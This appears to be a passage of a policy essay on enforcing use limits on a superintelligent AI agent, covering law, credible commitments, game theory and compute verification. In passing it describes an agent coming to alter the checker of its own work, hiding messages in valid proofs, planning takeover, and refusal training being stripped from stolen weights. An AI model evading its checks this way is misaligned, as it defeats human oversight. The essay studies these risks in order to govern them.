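The European position is the least certain. The AI Act distinguishes an AI system from the general-purpose model inside it. It covers companies that put a system "into service", including for their own use, but it covers models only when a company places them on the market. But under Recital 97, an explanatory passage, a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A superintelligent agent with tools and memory would presumably be such a system.

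Under an exemption in the same recital, a developer's duties should not apply when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo considers the arguments on both sides and treats the question as open. The theorem laboratory might fall within the exemption if it kept all its proofs to itself, but might not if it used them to check software that it sells.

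The Act also exempts systems "specifically developed" and put into service solely for scientific research. A laboratory probably couldn't escape the law by restricting a dangerous general agent to mathematics, because its developers built it to do far more than research.

The California and New York laws address internal use more directly. Large developers must explain how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so until then only California's applies.

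An undefined threshold is a particular problem for use limits, because people can loosen them gradually. The theorem laboratory might first let its agent read published papers, then run small programs to test conjectures, then correct the proof checker when it rejects a valid proof. Each change looks minor, but by the end the agent can alter the program that is supposed to check its work. Kwon and Casper describe a similar problem with a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day. If the company decides which changes are big enough to report, it may never report any.

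Regulators also have no independent way to check the summaries they receive. Under the proposed federal law, they could demand a model's weights, but only if they knew the model existed. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. Inspection of this kind would suit a use limit much better than a quarterly summary, since a laboratory could break the limit and restore it within a week.

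California's law protects certain employees who report dangers. If the laboratory's own managers breached the limits, this protection might matter more than any of the reporting duties, because the staff who run the agent would know what it was doing. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

### Why a promise not to use an agent is hard to believe

If nobody can inspect the laboratory, it has to persuade others that it will keep its agent on theorems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a similar problem between countries, namely how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily.

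The first difficulty is that having the AI changes what its owner would gain by breaking a promise to keep to the limits. A billion-dollar fine might deter a company today, but it would not deter one whose agent could earn that much in a day. The owner's intentions may also change. A government can lose an election, a laboratory can replace its director, and people may want different things once they have more power than they expected. An owner could therefore make the promise sincerely and still break it a few years later.

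Spending money to show good faith doesn't solve this. A country that meant to break its promise would spend the same amount, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. A better method is to reward the country for keeping its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that it could put assets in escrow, which it would get back if it kept the promise and lose if it didn't. This would work only if the assets were worth more than whatever the AI could bring, and few assets are worth that much.

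The strongest option is to make the forbidden use impossible, for example by ensuring that the AI lacks the dangerous capabilities. For the theorem laboratory, this means replacing a use limit with capability removal, and the removal methods work poorly on a superintelligent agent. Even if they worked, outsiders would have to confirm that the known agent lacked the capabilities and that the laboratory had no other agent hidden. An agent that can't design weapons might also help build a successor that can.

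Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about more realistic cases, in which a rival may doubt that the AI is as powerful as people claim or that its owner means any harm. Modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack. But reassurance mainly helps to calm rivals. If a laboratory's agent really could take over the world, people need the limit itself to hold, even if rivals already believe it will.

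### Restraint by one developer and by several

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes individual from collective capability restraint. A developer can practice individual restraint without anyone else's agreement. If it is ahead, it can "burn a lead" by slowing down to work on safety. It can also drop out of the race, perhaps because it refuses to be the one who causes a catastrophe, and publish safety research for others to use.

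Whether a laboratory can limit how it uses its agent without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. A laboratory that is two years ahead can restrict its agent to proving theorems for a while and lose nothing permanent, but one that is two months ahead will soon be overtaken if it does the same. Anthropic's revised policy makes roughly this distinction, since the company has reserved the right not to pause when it has no significant lead.

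Individual restraint is easy to start, but it leaves other developers free to continue. Carlsmith writes in an earlier essay on the routes to a solution that one actor can be cautious and good at judging risks while another is neither, and that each may take more risks for fear of the other. Collective restraint tries to address this by slowing several developers at once through regulation, treaties or pressure.

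Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcing the limits within one country. A regulator could require each company to show that its next step is safe, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. The companies would keep competing and would not have to share their secrets with one another.

The same arrangement is harder to set up between countries. To judge whether an American laboratory can safely widen its agent's work, an international body might need to know a great deal about how the agent works. If some of the body's staff came from China, the American government would expect the laboratory's secrets to leak. Countries could agree to share everything, but the leading country would give up its lead. They could also agree never to widen any agent's work, which would avoid the leak but make it difficult to do the safety research that a pause is supposed to allow.

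### When waiting is the better choice

Carlsmith thinks AI development may be less bleak than the prisoner's dilemma people often compare it to, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. In his example, a country believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it rushes to build superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

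Suppose Country A values extinction at 0, a world order it leads at 1, and the shared order that follows if both countries wait at s. If its rival waits, Country A gets 0.9s by waiting and 0.5 by rushing, so waiting is better when s is more than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

Carlsmith supposes that the shared order would be worth something between an order that Country A leads and one that its rival leads. Suppose a rival-led order is worth 0.5, which puts the halfway point at 0.75. If both countries rush, assume that each is equally likely to finish first and that only the winner's AI creates a risk. The values to Country A are then:

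| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country A waits | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country A rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Country A does best to wait if its rival waits and to rush if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. If the rival reasons the same way, neither country has a reason to switch once both are waiting or both are rushing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would be tempted to rush even if the other waited.

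The result depends on how bad life under the rival would be. If the shared order is always halfway in value, a government whose rival waits does better not to wait once it values a rival-led order at less than about 0.11. A government that considers foreign domination nearly as bad as extinction is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though it accepts the same risks.

Country A must also judge how likely its rival is to wait. With the values in the table, waiting is better if that chance is above 46%. If a rival-led order is worth only 0.2, the threshold rises to 84%. So a country can prefer mutual restraint and still rush because it doesn't trust its rival enough.

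In another version, rushing is never the better choice. If both countries rush and the two AIs are independent dangers, the chance that humanity survives both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Even when its rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.15 to Country A, less than the 0.20 it would get by waiting.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, lower the value of a race because of its dangers, and then lower the value of winning because a lead may not bring domination. If its rival waits, a country then gets 3 whether it waits or races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still better than waiting if the rival races, so on those numbers alone it would still be sensible to race. Their case depends more on a separate argument, that racing makes a rival more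 likely to race. Carlsmith's example gives a stronger reason to wait, because waiting is strictly better when the other side waits.

The rival's incentives change if it thinks there is no risk of extinction. Using the same values for the orders that could follow, the rival gets 1 by rushing alone and 0.75 by waiting with Country A. If Country A rushes, the rival gets 0.75 by rushing and 0.5 by waiting. It therefore does better to rush whatever Country A does. It also gains nothing from an agreement that both will wait, because it gets 0.75 whether both wait or both rush. If delay has any downside for it, it will prefer the race. Carlsmith notes that this is worse than a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, where the players at least want to cooperate. Better evidence about the risk might then help more than better treaty terms.

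These numbers describe a race to build agents, but the same reasoning applies to two countries that already have them and are deciding whether to lift their limits. The trust problem is probably worse for them, because a country that sees its rival start a huge data centre has time to respond, but it may not learn that its rival has lifted a use limit until the agent's work begins to show.

### Checking how a rival uses its chips

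The most developed plans for enforcing an agreement rely on chips, since companies need thousands of expensive, specialised ones to train leading models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites.

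Inspectors would first determine whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. This distinction is sensible for an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, but it does little to help enforce a limit on how a superintelligent agent is used. The same chips could run the same agent to prove theorems or to plan a takeover, and both would count as running an existing model. To enforce a use limit, inspectors would have to tell those two jobs apart.

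Some newer methods come closer to this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. For each piece of traffic, the device records the time and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The owner later declares what work the data centre did and shows that it accounts for the recorded traffic. If the declared work and the records match, inspectors can be satisfied that the chips did no undeclared work.

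Inspectors could then rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. This used to be difficult because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. An honest rerun might not match exactly, and a cheater could blame rounding for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inference on Nvidia hardware can be reproduced exactly, without slowing it down, as long as the software avoids one class of operations. The owner has to record details such as the type of chip, the exact model and how the work was divided among chips. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check a large operation, because inspectors need to rerun only a sample.

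Random sampling works well against a laboratory that misreports a sizeable share of its work. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one record in a million is false, the same confidence takes about three million checks. A laboratory has to misreport a great deal of computation to hide the training of a new model, but possibly very little to hide that it gave its agent a single forbidden question.

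Even perfect records could show only that a particular model received a particular request and gave a particular answer. Somebody would still have to decide the main question, which is whether the request was allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly leaves this problem out of its scope. For many kinds of work, inspectors would have to read requests that the laboratory may want to keep secret and understand answers that may be too difficult for them.

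Formal mathematics is an unusually good case for enforcement. Inspectors could require that only proofs accepted by a simple checker leave the cluster. They would still need to read the statements being proved, to catch requests like the one about the banking program. A very capable agent could also hide a message in the way it writes a valid proof. But this rule would be much easier to police than one that allowed the agent to give business advice and forbade it to manipulate anyone.

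Inspectors can also visit in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as possible now. Nuclear agreements have long used them, but they take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The strictest proposed audits, which would look for active deception, are not yet feasible. Occasional visits suit a ban on large data centres, which take a long time to build or hide. They work less well for a limit on how an agent is used, because the laboratory can switch its agent back to proving theorems before the inspectors arrive.

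The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors can't get enough assurance that the chips aren't doing forbidden work. Inspectors must then keep verifying that the chips stay off. Confirming that an agent isn't running is much easier than confirming that it is doing only what it should. A country that doesn't trust its rival therefore has a good reason to prefer a shutdown to a use limit, even if it would accept the limit in principle.

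### Stolen weights and open models

One laboratory's limit can also fail because somebody else gets the agent, or something like it. An agent's weights (its parameters) are stored in files that a thief can copy. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that AI companies could not prevent a capable state from stealing the weights. People generally put the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale. Only level five protects against the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states, and even level four would take much more than a few months of quick fixes to reach.

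If someone stole a copy of the agent, most limits on its use would no longer apply. The thief would have the agent without the task list, the classifiers, the token caps or the sealed environment. The copy would keep its refusal training, but people with the weights can undo that cheaply. Gaps in the agent's knowledge would be the only limit left, and they would last only until somebody taught it what it lacked. An agent with large unelicited capabilities is thus an especially attractive target, because the thief might get far more use out of it than its owner does, though the thief might also lose control of it.

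Rivals can also copy a model by training their own on its answers. A use limit partly protects against this. If the theorem laboratory publishes only the agent's proofs, rivals can learn to imitate its mathematics but would see few examples of it running a company.

Others may not need to steal anything to get a capability that a company restricts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading ones. If that gap persisted and a company restricted a new capability for two years, anyone with enough chips could freely use a similar capability for about the last 20 months. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

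Both figures describe ordinary models, and the gap could be quite different for superintelligent agents. If a leading laboratory used its agent to improve its own research, it might pull further ahead. If it limited the agent to proving theorems, open developers might catch up sooner. In either case, the laboratory's limit reduces the danger from its own agent, which could be the most capable in existence, but the limit can't keep the world safe for long.

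Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett recommends acting early because people may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it.

Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic progress was halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had paused in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a general pause, because fewer people would be working on it, or speed up if AIs did the research. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could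 probably enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

### What strict enforcement could cost

Carlsmith's main worry about capability restraint is that enforcing limits more reliably requires giving somebody more power. Countries that can't find a neutral referee may be drawn towards merging their work into a single project, or letting one country dominate the others and impose the rules. Policing secret research on algorithms would be worse still, because it could require a degree of surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. He also worries that democracies might restrain themselves and lose ground to authoritarian states that don't.

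Use limits raise this problem in an unusual form. Unlike a ban on building superintelligent agents, a limit on what companies ask them to do leaves somebody holding one in reserve, and whoever can lift the limit controls that agent. A government that took over enforcement could exempt its own armed forces. Unrestrained development could concentrate power just as much, as Carlsmith acknowledges, and restraint might give people time to prevent that.

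He also mentions "overhangs", in which progress builds up behind a restriction and then reaches a society that has not had time to adapt. A use limit seems likely to create a particularly large overhang, because the agent's full abilities are available the day the limit ends. After a ban on building ends, developers still have to build the agent, which gives everyone else some warning. The laboratory could reduce the shock by widening the permitted work in stages, but not if the limit collapses in an emergency or after a theft.

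These problems get worse the longer a limit has to last. Carlsmith says in a footnote that avoiding and handling the alignment problem are both most natural for a "way-station", an intermediate position from which people can go on to solve the problem. He doubts that permanent restraint is achievable or even desirable, partly because it would need permanent enforcement.

His rough estimate of how long to wait fits that view. He assumes a 0.1% annual chance of some other existential catastrophe and an annual death rate of about 0.75%, and supposes that safe superintelligence would remove both. Delay is then worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this should be easy for the first few years, when safety researchers can make the simplest discoveries, though perhaps not for decades. By that standard, the theorem laboratory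 could justify several years of restriction if it or others were learning how to trust the agent with more. If nobody was, each extra year would involve the same deaths and risk of other catastrophes without bringing the end of the restriction any closer.
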